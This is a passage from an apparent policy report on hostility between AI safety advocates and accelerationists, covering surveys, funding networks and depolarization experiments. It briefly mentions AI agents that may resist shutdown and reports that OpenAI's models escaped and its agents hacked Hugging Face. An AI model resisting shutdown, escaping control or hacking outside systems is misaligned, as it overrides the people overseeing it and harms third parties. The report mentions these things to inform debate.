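The largest gap concerns trade-offs. Two guests can agree that extinction is unacceptable and still disagree about how many years they would delay cures to make it 1% less likely. An interviewer who asks only how dangerous AI is may never reveal this difference in values. The result therefore applies better to arguments about risk than to arguments about a slowdown.

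Part of the divide may come from what people have read. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other saw future AI as an agent that may resist. Respondents rated the claim that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI better at science than the best human scientists) built soon gave it 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who never wanted it built gave it 1.8.

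The least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. (The paper's summary puts the share who had heard of it at only 21%, which doesn't match its table.) The most worried respondents, in turn, were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

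The survey is weak evidence that teaching sceptics about safety would close the gap. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The survey also predates the advances of 2026, so fewer experts would probably now agree, as 42% did then, that AGI is too far off to worry about. The most relevant finding for hostility is that only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Respondents from industry rejected that claim at least as firmly as the safety researchers did. If that still holds, many engineers whom safety advocates might take for opponents are not opposed to safety work.

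### Moral conviction and fear

In 2005 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with strong moral convictions about an issue wanted more distance from those who disagreed, and that this wasn't just because they held their opinions more strongly. Fear adds to the effect, because someone who thinks an opponent's plan might kill their children has little reason to stay friendly.

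Both AI camps have convictions and fears of this kind. Coxon, for example, charges that the companies are gambling with lives. On the other side, Pentagon official Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety comes from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reported, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Some of the moral objections have little to do with AI. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) objects that effective altruists treat a parent's preference for their own child over a distant stranger as an evolutionary defect. Safety tests would not settle that complaint, because it is about whom people owe loyalty to.

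High stakes alone don't produce hostility, though, as Lifland's polite disagreement with Amodei shows. Fear probably turns into hostility more easily when people think their opponents are hiding a danger they know about, or have made one up for gain. So people's beliefs about their opponents' financial motives matter a good deal.

### Money and power

Someone who stands to lose from a rule has a reason to discredit the people who propose it. Each camp says the other is driven by money, and both claims deserve the same scrutiny.

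Johnston made the case against the accelerationists. He ran keyword searches on X with the help of AI tools, collected his 10,000-odd posts, and identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, among them that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that METR deserves suspicion. The busiest accounts included:

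- the White House;
- the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz;
- the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts;
- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with industry ties;
- Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes AI regulation and doesn't disclose its donors.

A few heavy posters were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

Because Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing the backlash, he can't say what share of all critics have ties to the industry. Having ties also doesn't mean that someone was told to post. Posts would have surged after Coxon's resignation without any coordination, since his thread had 173 million views. And one of the nine "lines of attack", that existing liability law can do the job of new regulation, is an ordinary policy argument that someone could make in good faith.

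Accelerationists argue that a few rich donors built the safety movement from the top down. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology, has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces more than $1 billion to a small circle that includes the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

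The donors' own figures support her claim about the scale of funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Moskovitz's main philanthropic vehicle. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin* also covers smaller donors, such as Longview Philanthropy, which directed over $60 million in 2025.

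Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, goes further and argues that effective altruists planned the whole campaign for a slowdown. He points out in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, that two nonprofits helped organise the employees' letter of July 2026. One of their leaders, Page Hedley, had been a director at Longview, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. Like Johnston, Wang relies on who worked where, who paid whom, and how soon one event followed another. This evidence shows that people who know each other organised a letter, but not that they manufactured the worry behind it. OpenAI itself disclosed the escape of its models, which came a week before the letter.

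Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, makes a more careful version of the charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He thinks that Coxon's fears are heartfelt but that an organised network planned the publicity around his resignation. Both can be true, just as an accelerationist can be sincere and also have a publicist.

The worry about power applies even if everyone involved is sincere. Safety advocates want outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and somebody will choose those evaluators. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares them to the "counter-disinformation" experts of the social media era, whom it accuses of censoring in the name of neutral expertise. It also notes that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, but his views on immigration have no bearing on whether METR's tests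 are sound.

Accelerationists have a stronger argument about funding. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for Epoch AI, which it calls "a public source of truth" on AI progress, with $68 million. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An accelerationist can reasonably ask whether the funding would continue if these groups reported that AI was safer than expected. Safety advocates ask the same question about research that AI companies pay for.

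In the network's defence, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organisation backs nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics claim. He also observed that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears these donors pay to publicise. If the donors' money had shaped American opinion, people would presumably share the donors' fears. This is a good answer to Sacks, who blames "propaganda money" for the fact that only 39% of Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 83% of people in China.

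Both camps have substantial political funding. Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that by October 2026 the group had reported a quarter without new donations, and safety groups had become a major force in election funding. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million of midterm election spending by industry-aligned groups and $44.4 million by safety groups and populist critics of AI.

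If money and power are driving the hostility, attacks should cluster around bills and elections, come mostly from people with something to gain or lose, and subside once a law settles the matter. Someone could check this around the midterms by repeating Johnston's searches for the weeks before and after 3 November and adding searches for attacks by safety advocates.

### Attention

Hostility also attracts attention. In 2021 Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. The odds that people shared a post rose by about 67% with each extra word referring to the opposing side. AI commentators post on the same platforms, and many need an audience to win subscribers, donors or investors. A writer who praises one part of an opponent's proposal will probably reach fewer people than one who calls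 it a plot. This would make the camps look angrier than they are, because readers mostly see the posts that spread.

### Match the remedy to the cause

These causes reinforce each other, and mistaken beliefs about the other camp can worsen all of them. Organisers should still guess which matters most for the people they hope to reach, because each calls for a different remedy. A good conversation is unlikely to stop a paid campaigner, and disclosure rules won't reassure a researcher who expects to die. Evidence about remedies can also help identify the cause. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, talking with a chatbot that supported the other party but unexpectedly agreed with the participant reduced dislike by about five points. Participants' own opinions didn't change, which suggests that part of their dislike came from assuming that party and opinion always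 go together.

| Cause | Remedy that could reach it | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Group identity | Friendly contact; people who publicly break with their camp on an issue | A label changes how warmly people rate someone whose views they already know |
| Policy disagreement | Negotiation over a specific bill | Ratings follow a person's views, and the label adds little |
| Different forecasts and causal beliefs | Joint studies and tests that both camps agree on in advance | Each camp can name evidence that would change its mind |
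| Moral conviction and fear | Safeguards against what each camp fears; leaders who acknowledge those fears | Hostility rises after alarming news, mostly among people who see the greatest danger |
| Money and power | Disclosure of funding; evaluators whom both camps help choose | Attacks rise before votes and come mostly from people with a stake |
| Attention | Changes to what platforms promote; hosts who invite less combative guests | An author's hostile posts spread further than the same author's civil ones |
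| Mistaken beliefs | Accurate information about what ordinary members think | People guess that the other camp is more extreme than its members' own answers show |

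## Weigh the one-off treatments

Many of the remedies researchers have tested for partisan dislike take less than ten minutes. Someone watches a video, reads a page or argues with a chatbot, then answers questions about the other party. These one-off treatments are cheap and well tested, so anyone who wants to reduce hostility over AI will probably come across them early. They reduce dislike, but most of the reduction disappears within a week or two.

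### Twenty-five treatments in one test

Until recently nobody could say which treatment worked best, because each team used its own questions and sample. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* by testing many treatments at once. Their open call, which offered cash prizes and authorship, drew 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries. With help from 29 experts, they chose 25 and randomly assigned each of 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to one treatment or to a comparison group.

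The team measured dislike with a feeling thermometer and a dictator game, in which participants chose how much of 50 cents to give an opponent. People in the main comparison group gave 17.6 cents, and the treatments added 2.2 cents on average. Of the 25 treatments, 23 lowered dislike, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. Six lowered support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, by up to 5.8 points, and five lowered support for partisan violence by up to 2.8 points.

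The winning treatment was a Heineken advert. As *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes it, six people state their views on subjects such as feminism and climate change, then pair off to assemble furniture that turns out to be a bar. Each person sees a film of their partner's opinions only after they have built it. They can then leave or talk it over with a beer, and all three pairs stay.

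The runner-up treatment lowered dislike by 10.2 points. It told participants that the news media stir up conflict to keep their audiences, and that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is sick of it. Cameron Hecht, one of its designers, explained in the University of Rochester's *Research-backed ways to bridge America's political divide* that people resent manipulation, and the treatment directs that resentment at the media. But it also raised support for undemocratic practices, as did two other treatments that lowered dislike. An AI version would also add another accusation of manipulation to a dispute that already has many.

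One treatment that misfired more seriously was a video of unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had collapsed, ending with the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points. The most conservative Republicans drove the increase, and the researchers suspect that many of them saw the Capitol riot as a legitimate protest. James Druckman, a co-author, suggested that viewers may instead have concluded that democracy needs violent defenders. Either way, anyone who wants to show the AI camps footage of this spring's attacks as a warning should test it first, measuring support for violence as well as warmth toward the other camp.

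Stories about how suffering had shaped opponents' views lowered dislike by only about 2 points, and telling people that their own party was dominating politics had no effect. Pointing out how much the parties agree on policy lowered dislike by about 3.4 points. Showing people likeable individuals from the other side, or an identity that both sides share, worked best. Correcting false beliefs about opponents did the most to reduce support for undemocratic practices, but rather less to reduce dislike. Some of the weak results are useful because an organiser from either AI camp, where people tend to trust arguments, might easily have expected explanations to work best.

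The experts' more important mistake was about violence. Before seeing the results, 98 academics and 51 practitioners predicted that the treatments that reduced dislike most would also tend to reduce support for violence, with a correlation of about 0.5. The actual correlation across the 25 treatments was -0.02. Treatments that reduced dislike did tend to make people more comfortable with having opponents as friends and keener on cooperation between the parties. The four that reduced dislike most also reduced support for undemocratic candidates. Voelkel's earlier experiments may have found no such benefit because they reduced dislike less. For the AI camps, this again suggests that reducing dislike is more likely to make cooperation easier than to reduce threats.

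### How fast the effects fade

Two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 of the participants again. They retested ten treatments, including the seven that had reduced dislike most. Six of the ten still had a detectable effect on dislike. On average, about 32% of the original reduction remained.

Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood reached a gloomier conclusion in *Why Depolarization is Hard*. They pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average drop of 5.4 points, the figure used in the workshop example. Three quarters of that drop had disappeared after one week and nearly all of it after two, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*.

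They then tried two ways to strengthen the treatments. In one experiment, with 3,500 respondents, some people received several treatments in a single sitting, in case the effects added up. In the other, with more than 5,000, some people received a repeat treatment later. Neither approach produced a substantially larger or longer-lasting drop. The authors concluded that such treatments are good for studying the psychology of polarization but can't on their own reduce conflict across a society. They would focus instead on how leaders behave and what the political system rewards.

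The megastudy's encouraging results and the later paper's discouraging ones conflict less than they seem to. The average effects are almost the same, at 5.0 and 5.4 points. More of the effect remained after two weeks in the megastudy, but its researchers retested mostly their strongest treatments. They never expected a single online session to have a large and lasting effect. They were looking for strategies that politicians, schools or platforms could apply repeatedly.

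The one real disagreement left is whether repetition helps. Several members of the megastudy team think it does. In *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments*, Hall, Solomon and colleagues (2025) gave people three brief treatments over a week. One showed members of the two parties getting on well, and the others covered what each side really thinks and what the parties have in common. Dislike was still lower a month later, including dislike of a specific opponent each participant knew and had named beforehand.

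This may be partly because the teams asked different questions. Holliday and his co-authors looked for a substantial gain from repetition, while Hall's team looked for any effect after a month, so a small lasting effect could fit both results. The choice of treatments may matter too. The finding about a known person is the most interesting for the AI camps, because many people in them have worked with someone on the other side.

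The sociologist Turgut Keskintürk argued in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (2025) that a treatment briefly brings certain thoughts to mind but doesn't change the underlying disposition, so very little of its effect should last. His account fits the speed of the decay well, but it fits Hall's result less well, unless the participants were still thinking about three short treatments a month later.

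### Talking to a machine

Several teams have tried using a chatbot as the political opponent in a conversation, since it is available to anyone at any hour and can play any part.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Americans each chose an issue and wrote down their position. They then chatted with a bot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group was the people whose bot claimed to belong to their own party and agreed with them.

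The opponent who agreed with participants produced the drop of about five points already mentioned, mostly by making them warmer toward the other party. A bot from their own party that disagreed with them narrowed the gap in feelings toward the two parties by 3.1 points, but mainly because they cooled toward their own, which is little improvement. At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered again, and the groups no longer differed in how they felt about either party.

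*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, an experiment with about 3,270 people in Britain and the United States, found that counterarguments from someone's own party left a smaller gap in feelings than counterarguments from opponents or neutrals. The experiment measured only the gap, so the result may reflect the same cooling toward friends.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports five experiments with 3,960 partisans in total. The researchers first tested whether people would be willing to talk with an opponent. Participants chose between discussing immigration with an opponent for three minutes and contemplating their own death for a period that the researchers adjusted until each person found the two equally unpleasant. Talking to a human opponent was as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of contemplating death, and talking to a bot was as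 unpleasant as 5.1 minutes.

In another of the experiments, Democrats spent ten minutes asking a "Republican" bot about environmental policy. Afterwards they rated Republicans at an average of 29 degrees, compared with 17 among people who had argued with a bot about cats and dogs or played Space Invaders. A further experiment had people choose between a real conversation with a member of the other party and three minutes of contemplating death. Of those who had talked to an opposing bot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. Again, the warmth didn't last. In the largest follow-up, a gain of nearly 10 points had shrunk to about 1 a week later, too little to distinguish from zero, although a second analysis suggested that about a fifth of the effect survived.

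The bots were more extreme than the real partisans they imitated, but Democrats' beliefs about Republicans were even less accurate, so talking to the bot corrected them. Republicans, who already had a fairly good idea of what Democrats thought about the environment, learned less and warmed less toward them. A bot like this can only help someone whose beliefs about the other side are less accurate than the bot's portrayal.

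Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked whether people gain more from defending their own view or from playing devil's advocate. Most of their 527 participants argued with a bot, which always took the opposite position, and a few wrote an essay alone. People who defended their own view softened more toward those who disagreed, but the gain had gone by the second session two weeks later. (That session covered a new issue, so it doesn't show whether they still felt kinder toward opponents on the first one.)

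The devil's advocates gained less at first, perhaps because the bot was arguing eloquently for what they already believed. Those who wrote the opposing case alone reported understanding the other side better than those who argued it against the bot. The devil's advocates showed signs of becoming better at seeing other points of view in the weeks between sessions, but the team hadn't planned that analysis, and the group that argued without a bot had only ten people left by then. For the two camps, writing the other side's best case alone still looks more promising than arguing it against a bot.

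The figures below use each study's own measure, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Reduction in dislike straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Voelkel and colleagues, 25 treatments | 5.0 points on average | About 32% after two weeks, among the treatments retested |
| *Why Depolarization is Hard*, 77 treatments | 5.4 points on average | Almost nothing after two weeks |
| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, best condition | 5.3 points on the gap between parties | No detectable difference after a month |
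| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, largest follow-up | 9.8 points of warmth | About 1 point after a week |

Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reported that a chatbot reduced polarization over the Ukraine war by 20 percentage points and that the effect lasted a month. But the chatbot appears to have changed opinions about the war, not feelings about opponents, so it isn't a model for reducing hostility between the AI camps.

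### Would they work on the AI camps?

All these experiments recruited ordinary partisans, and most paid them for a few minutes of attention. The AI camps differ from these participants in several ways, most of which make the treatments look less promising.

A five-minute video that moves people slightly is attractive when it can reach fifty million of them, but this quarrel probably has only a few thousand committed people, and organisers could invite a good share of them to dinner. Small numbers also make a lasting effect almost impossible to detect. If a third of the average 5.4-point effect survived, detecting the remaining 1.8 points would take about 3,000 people in each group under the assumptions of the workshop example, or about 1,100 if everyone had also been surveyed beforehand.

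Members also know a lot about each other's arguments. Several of the treatments seem to work by surprise, and a safety researcher who has argued with accelerationists online for three years may not be surprised by a bot imitating one. Members may still be wrong about what ordinary people in the other camp think of them, and a treatment aimed at that error has a better chance. But many would also recognise that the exercise was meant to change their attitudes, and some would object to the bot itself, since an accelerationist is unlikely to be reassured by a safety advocate played by Anthropic's Claude.

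This evidence suggests that strong commitment is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The megastudy found few signs that treatments worked better on some groups than others, though it wasn't large enough to settle the matter. In the synthetic contact experiments, the small gain in warmth that remained after a week was concentrated among the most extreme partisans. But the careers of extreme partisans in online surveys usually don't depend on the dispute. Participants also took part because they were paid, and the people most invested in the AI dispute seem the least likely to volunteer.

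The worst problem is that competing messages can cancel a treatment's effect, according to the megastudy, and people in the AI camps see those messages all day, often as part of their jobs. Someone who watches the beer advert may open X the next day and find a White House meme about effective altruists, or a post accusing their employer of gambling with human lives. If most of the effect disappears in a week among ordinary voters, it probably disappears faster among people in these camps.

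### What they are still good for

A treatment whose effect lasts only an afternoon is enough for an afternoon meeting. One of the megastudy's best performers, with an effect of 9 points, was mostly a set of short videos of people talking about what others tend to miss about them. Workshop participants could do the same in person in the first 15 minutes, before any discussion of compute limits. Any lasting change has to come from the conversation that follows. A treatment might also help to recruit participants, since the bot conversation made people somewhat more willing to meet a real opponent. However, the gain was only 6 percentage points, and the alternative to the meeting was contemplating death. People who can simply decline an invitation may be harder to persuade.

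One-off treatments are also a cheap way to find out what is driving the hostility. Before paying for a year of negotiations, organisers could show one group of respondents a likeable member of the other camp and another group a real policy concession from that camp, then compare how warmly each group feels toward the other camp. This test can work even if the effects fade after the survey.

The people most like the experiments' participants are onlookers, such as engineers who haven't picked a side, congressional staff, or Republicans who first heard of effective altruism in September. There are many of them, and they know less about the camps and don't spend all day reading about the feud. A short film of a safety researcher and a startup founder who like each other and still disagree might do some good if it came out in the week of a hearing or a vote. A general campaign would probably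 be a waste, because the warmth would have faded by the time it mattered. Both camps would have to make the film together, because a film made by only one would be an advert for that camp.

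## Correct mistaken beliefs about the other camp

Part of the dislike between two groups can come from each side overestimating how extreme the other is and how much the other hates them. People treat their opponents according to these mistaken beliefs, and the opponents, who see only the behavior, conclude that their own low opinion was right. If this is happening between the AI camps, accurate information might interrupt it, and providing that information would take much less effort than a year of negotiations.

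Psychologists call a guess about what the other group believes, wants or feels a meta-perception. *An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (Novak, Ramsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to correct one, which is to have participants guess how opponents would answer a question and then show them the real answers. The guide comes from Beyond Conflict, a nonprofit that promotes the method, but it makes fairly modest claims about the results and recommends corrections mainly as preparation for a meeting.

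### How wrong partisans are

Americans misjudge who belongs to each party. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found that people thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was about 6%. People also thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. Ahler and Sood tested whether respondents were bad with numbers or wanted to disparage the other party, and concluded that they sincerely held these beliefs. People who learned the true figures saw the other party's supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them.

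People also misjudge how the other side feels about them. *Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Predict Intergroup Hostility Between American Political Partisans* (Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 people and followed another 2,707 over time. It found that Democrats and Republicans disliked each other about equally, but each party thought the other's prejudice was about twice as strong as it was.

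Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, studied how people expect opponents to react to something their own side does. Participants read about one party trying to change a rule at the other's expense, for example by making a governor from the other party disclose their taxes. Some read that their own party was doing this and guessed how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it to theirs and said how much they disliked it. Among the 408 people in the first experiment, the guesses were far more negative than the real reactions, and Democrats and Republicans were equally inaccurate. Replacing the party names with "Party A" and "Party B" made no significant difference, so people seem to expect anger from any political rival.

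The mistake largely disappeared in an experiment with 499 people where the party in the story was giving up an advantage. *The General Fault in Our Fault Lines* (Ruggeri et al., 2021) tested 10,207 people in 26 countries and also found that beliefs about political opponents were too negative.

Much of this research has a measurement problem. Lelkes argued in a talk that a popular question format, combined with inattentive respondents, makes people look more wrong about the average opponent than they are. On this view, people mainly fail to see how much opponents differ from one another, and correcting that did reduce dislike. The underlying work, whose summary Lewis (2024) reprints in *All Sides*, drew on surveys and experiments with 9,405 people. If the same holds for the AI camps, a safety advocate may be roughly right about the typical accelerationist's views but not know that, say, a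 third of accelerationists reject those views.

### What changed after a correction

In their last experiment, with 1,122 people, Lees and Cikara showed some participants how opponents had actually reacted, next to the participants' own guesses. These participants then rated the other party about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale of deliberate obstruction. The correction worked best on those who had been most wrong. A follow-up a week later found no remaining effect, though it was probably too small to detect one.

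Correcting beliefs about violence produced larger changes. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found that partisans overestimated their opponents' support for violence and willingness to use it by 245% to 442%. A short correction reduced partisans' own support for violence by 34% and their willingness to take part in it by 44%, and the effect was still present about a month later. Almost all partisans reject violence, so these are large relative reductions from a low starting level. The Polarization Research Lab notes in a review that the study found no effect on dislike. It also notes that participants weren't paid for accurate guesses, and payment would probably have made their initial guesses more accurate.

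In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023) argue that people who say they value democracy put up with politicians who undermine it because they fear the other side will undermine it first. Someone who would keep the rules if opponents did may see no point in keeping them alone. In a survey of 1,973 partisans, the more people expected opponents to break democratic norms, the more willing they were to break them themselves.

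To test this, Braley and colleagues asked partisans seven questions about the other side's commitment to democracy and gave the true answer after each one. In two such experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, participants became more committed to democratic norms, less willing to vote for candidates who break them, and warmer toward the other side. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025) repeated the experiment in Germany, which has several rival parties. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert democratic norms was 0.25 without the correction and 0.19 with it, a slightly larger effect than in the original.

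The same kind of fear could easily drive the AI quarrel. A safety group that expects accelerationists to buy the next Congress has a reason to raise money first, and accelerationists who hear about the fundraising have a reason to raise more. This can happen even if neither side dislikes the other. Correcting beliefs about what opponents are prepared to do therefore looks more useful than correcting beliefs about whether they are nice people.

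Corrections may work on leaders too. *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators' Support for Undemocratic Practices* (Druckman, Kang et al., 2023) surveyed 531 state legislators. They overestimated how much the other party's voters supported undemocratic practices, by more than 20 points out of 100. Legislators whose guesses were corrected supported such practices less themselves (7.8) than those whose guesses were not (11.3). The corrected group also disliked the other party less (60 compared with 64), but that difference was statistically uncertain. Only about 8% of the legislators invited took part, and they may have been unusually open to persuasion.

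Some of these mistaken beliefs are about the other camp's character. Puryear and colleagues found in *Overestimation of Opponents' Immorality Fuels Political Divide* that people overestimate how many of their opponents accept obvious moral wrongs. In a study of 202 people, those who learned that a particular opponent condemned such wrongs were less likely to dehumanise that opponent and slightly more willing to join an organisation that brings the parties together. A similar message would be easy to write for the AI camps. Many people in each would probably benefit from hearing that the other thinks human extinction would be terrible and wants sick people to get new medicines.

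### The case against corrections

*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) makes three objections. Two of its co-authors, Lelkes and Westwood, also showed how quickly one-off treatments fade.

Researchers first followed 9,810 partisans and found that people's estimates of the other party varied widely from one survey to the next. They argue that beliefs this changeable are probably weak and unlikely to cause something as steady as partisan dislike. For many people, ordinary changes in these estimates would also outweigh the effect of a correction within a month. The researchers then pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence that corrections work to be weak. Finally, in experiments with 2,846 people, they corrected beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy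 views and support for undemocratic practices. The corrections had no consistent effect on dislike, support for violence or support for undemocratic practices.

The first objection implies that there may be hardly any belief to correct, since someone who answers 30 in March and 50 in April may be making up a number each time a researcher asks. But answers that vary from month to month can still be too high on average. Moore-Berg and colleagues found that people overestimated opponents' hostility consistently over time. According to More in Common's *From Our Archives*, only 3.5% of Democrats and 2.4% of Republicans supported someone who threw rocks at an opposing protester, while roughly four in ten people in each party believed that members of the other party would. Random variation wouldn't push nearly everyone's errors in the same direction. *Why Partisans Feel Hated* (Lees, Cikara and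 Druckman, 2024) treats changes in people's answers as informative, and examines what changes in a person's life go along with feeling more hated.

This upholds the finding that people are wrong about each other, but it doesn't show that their mistakes make them hostile. The critics seem to be right that we shouldn't expect corrections to reduce dislike much. The results conflict on whether corrections reduce support for violence and rule-breaking. The German replication, which came after the critics' paper, favours corrections, as does the megastudy, in which they were among the best ways to lower support for undemocratic practices.

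Many people in the AI camps argue about AI for a living, so their beliefs may also be steadier than voters' beliefs. Steadier beliefs would influence conduct more but would be harder to change. Organisers can check how steady the beliefs are by asking some respondents the same questions twice, a month apart.

A rival explanation is that people worry more about what their own side thinks. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* summarises three studies by You and Lee, which found that partisans overestimate how much members of their own party want them to hate the other one. In one study, these beliefs explained 8.4 times as much of the variation in dislike as beliefs about opponents did. Correcting partisans' beliefs about their own party lowered both dislike and support for violence. An accelerationist may sneer at "doomers" partly because he thinks his friends expect it, and learning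 that most of them find it tiresome might help.

### What the AI camps get wrong about each other

The evidence on AI is thin and old. In a survey that Grace (2017) described for the research group AI Impacts, most of the 118 machine learning researchers who answered thought that concerns about future AI risk came largely from misunderstanding AI research. Many said people didn't understand that the impressive examples were nearly everything the systems could do, that AI could handle only very precisely specified problems, and that nobody knew how to build general AI.

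Grace took the technical criticism seriously and concluded that general AI was probably further off than it had seemed. But Grace also suspected that the researchers had misread the people they were criticising. Many researchers assume that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, so they suppose that anyone who is worried expects it soon. A safety advocate could accept everything the researchers said about the AI of 2017 and still think the problem needed decades of work.

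Those technical objections are out of date after nine years of progress, and Grace's account of the misreading was an impression. The misreading is still a good example of the kind of mistake to look for, because it concerns why people hold a view. Safety advocates may make a similar mistake when they conclude that a sceptic who gives a low probability of catastrophe doesn't care about it. Some sceptical forecasters consider even a 1% risk high. Field's finding that few AI experts think safety work often slows progress could also correct a mistaken belief, if safety advocates would have guessed a much higher number.

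### A survey the two camps could run

The survey outlined earlier, which measures warmth, trust and policy views, needs only a few more questions to measure these mistaken beliefs. A team with members from both camps could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose five policy questions.** Each camp picks two, and the two agree on the fifth. Otherwise organisers will be tempted to choose questions on which they expect a heartwarming result.
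2. **Have each camp vouch for the wording.** Two or three well-known people from each camp read the questions and the plan for finding respondents. They sign a public statement, before anyone answers, that both are fair.
3. **Sample both camps.** About 150 people from each would be enough for a first attempt. Ordinary members and leaders should be separate groups.
4. **Ask for people's own views, then for guesses.** Respondents answer the five questions, then imagine 100 ordinary members of the other camp and say how many would give each answer. They do the same for their own camp.
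5. **Reward accuracy.** The organisers could give money to a charity chosen by whoever guesses best, since small payments won't interest investors.
6. **Publish everything.** This includes the questions on which people guessed correctly and those on which the other camp turned out to be worse than expected.

The five questions might cover:

- whether the government should require outside testing of the most capable models before release;
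- whether companies should pay for harm their models cause even if they followed normal safety practice;
- whether the United States should pause development now even if China doesn't;
- whether one federal law should replace state laws on AI;
- whether data centres should get permits faster.

Corrections about violence have the most encouraging results, so the sixth question should be whether it is ever acceptable to send threatening messages to the other camp's leaders. Druckman, Kang and colleagues asked legislators a very similar question about party leaders.

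Take the question about outside testing. **All the figures below are invented.**

| Answer | Accelerationists' own answers | What safety advocates guessed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 45% | 75% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 15% |
| Somewhat support | 20% | 7% |
| Strongly support | 15% | 3% |

In this example, 35% of accelerationists support required testing, but safety advocates guessed 10% on average, a gap of 25 points. With 150 people in each camp, the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Even if each safety advocate's guess varied randomly by 20 points from month to month, their average would move by less than 2 points.

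Suppose also that 90% of safety advocates support testing and that accelerationists guessed 94%. That gap is within the margin of error, so accelerationists judged the safety camp's view accurately on this question, and the published results should include that finding.

An accurate headline for these results would be "Most accelerationists oppose required testing, but about a third support it, over three times as many as safety advocates guessed." "Accelerationists back safety testing" would be false, because 65% of them oppose it. Publishing the whole table would be better still. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (Markant, Sah and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of displaying opponents' answers and found that people remembered the answers best when they saw the full spread.

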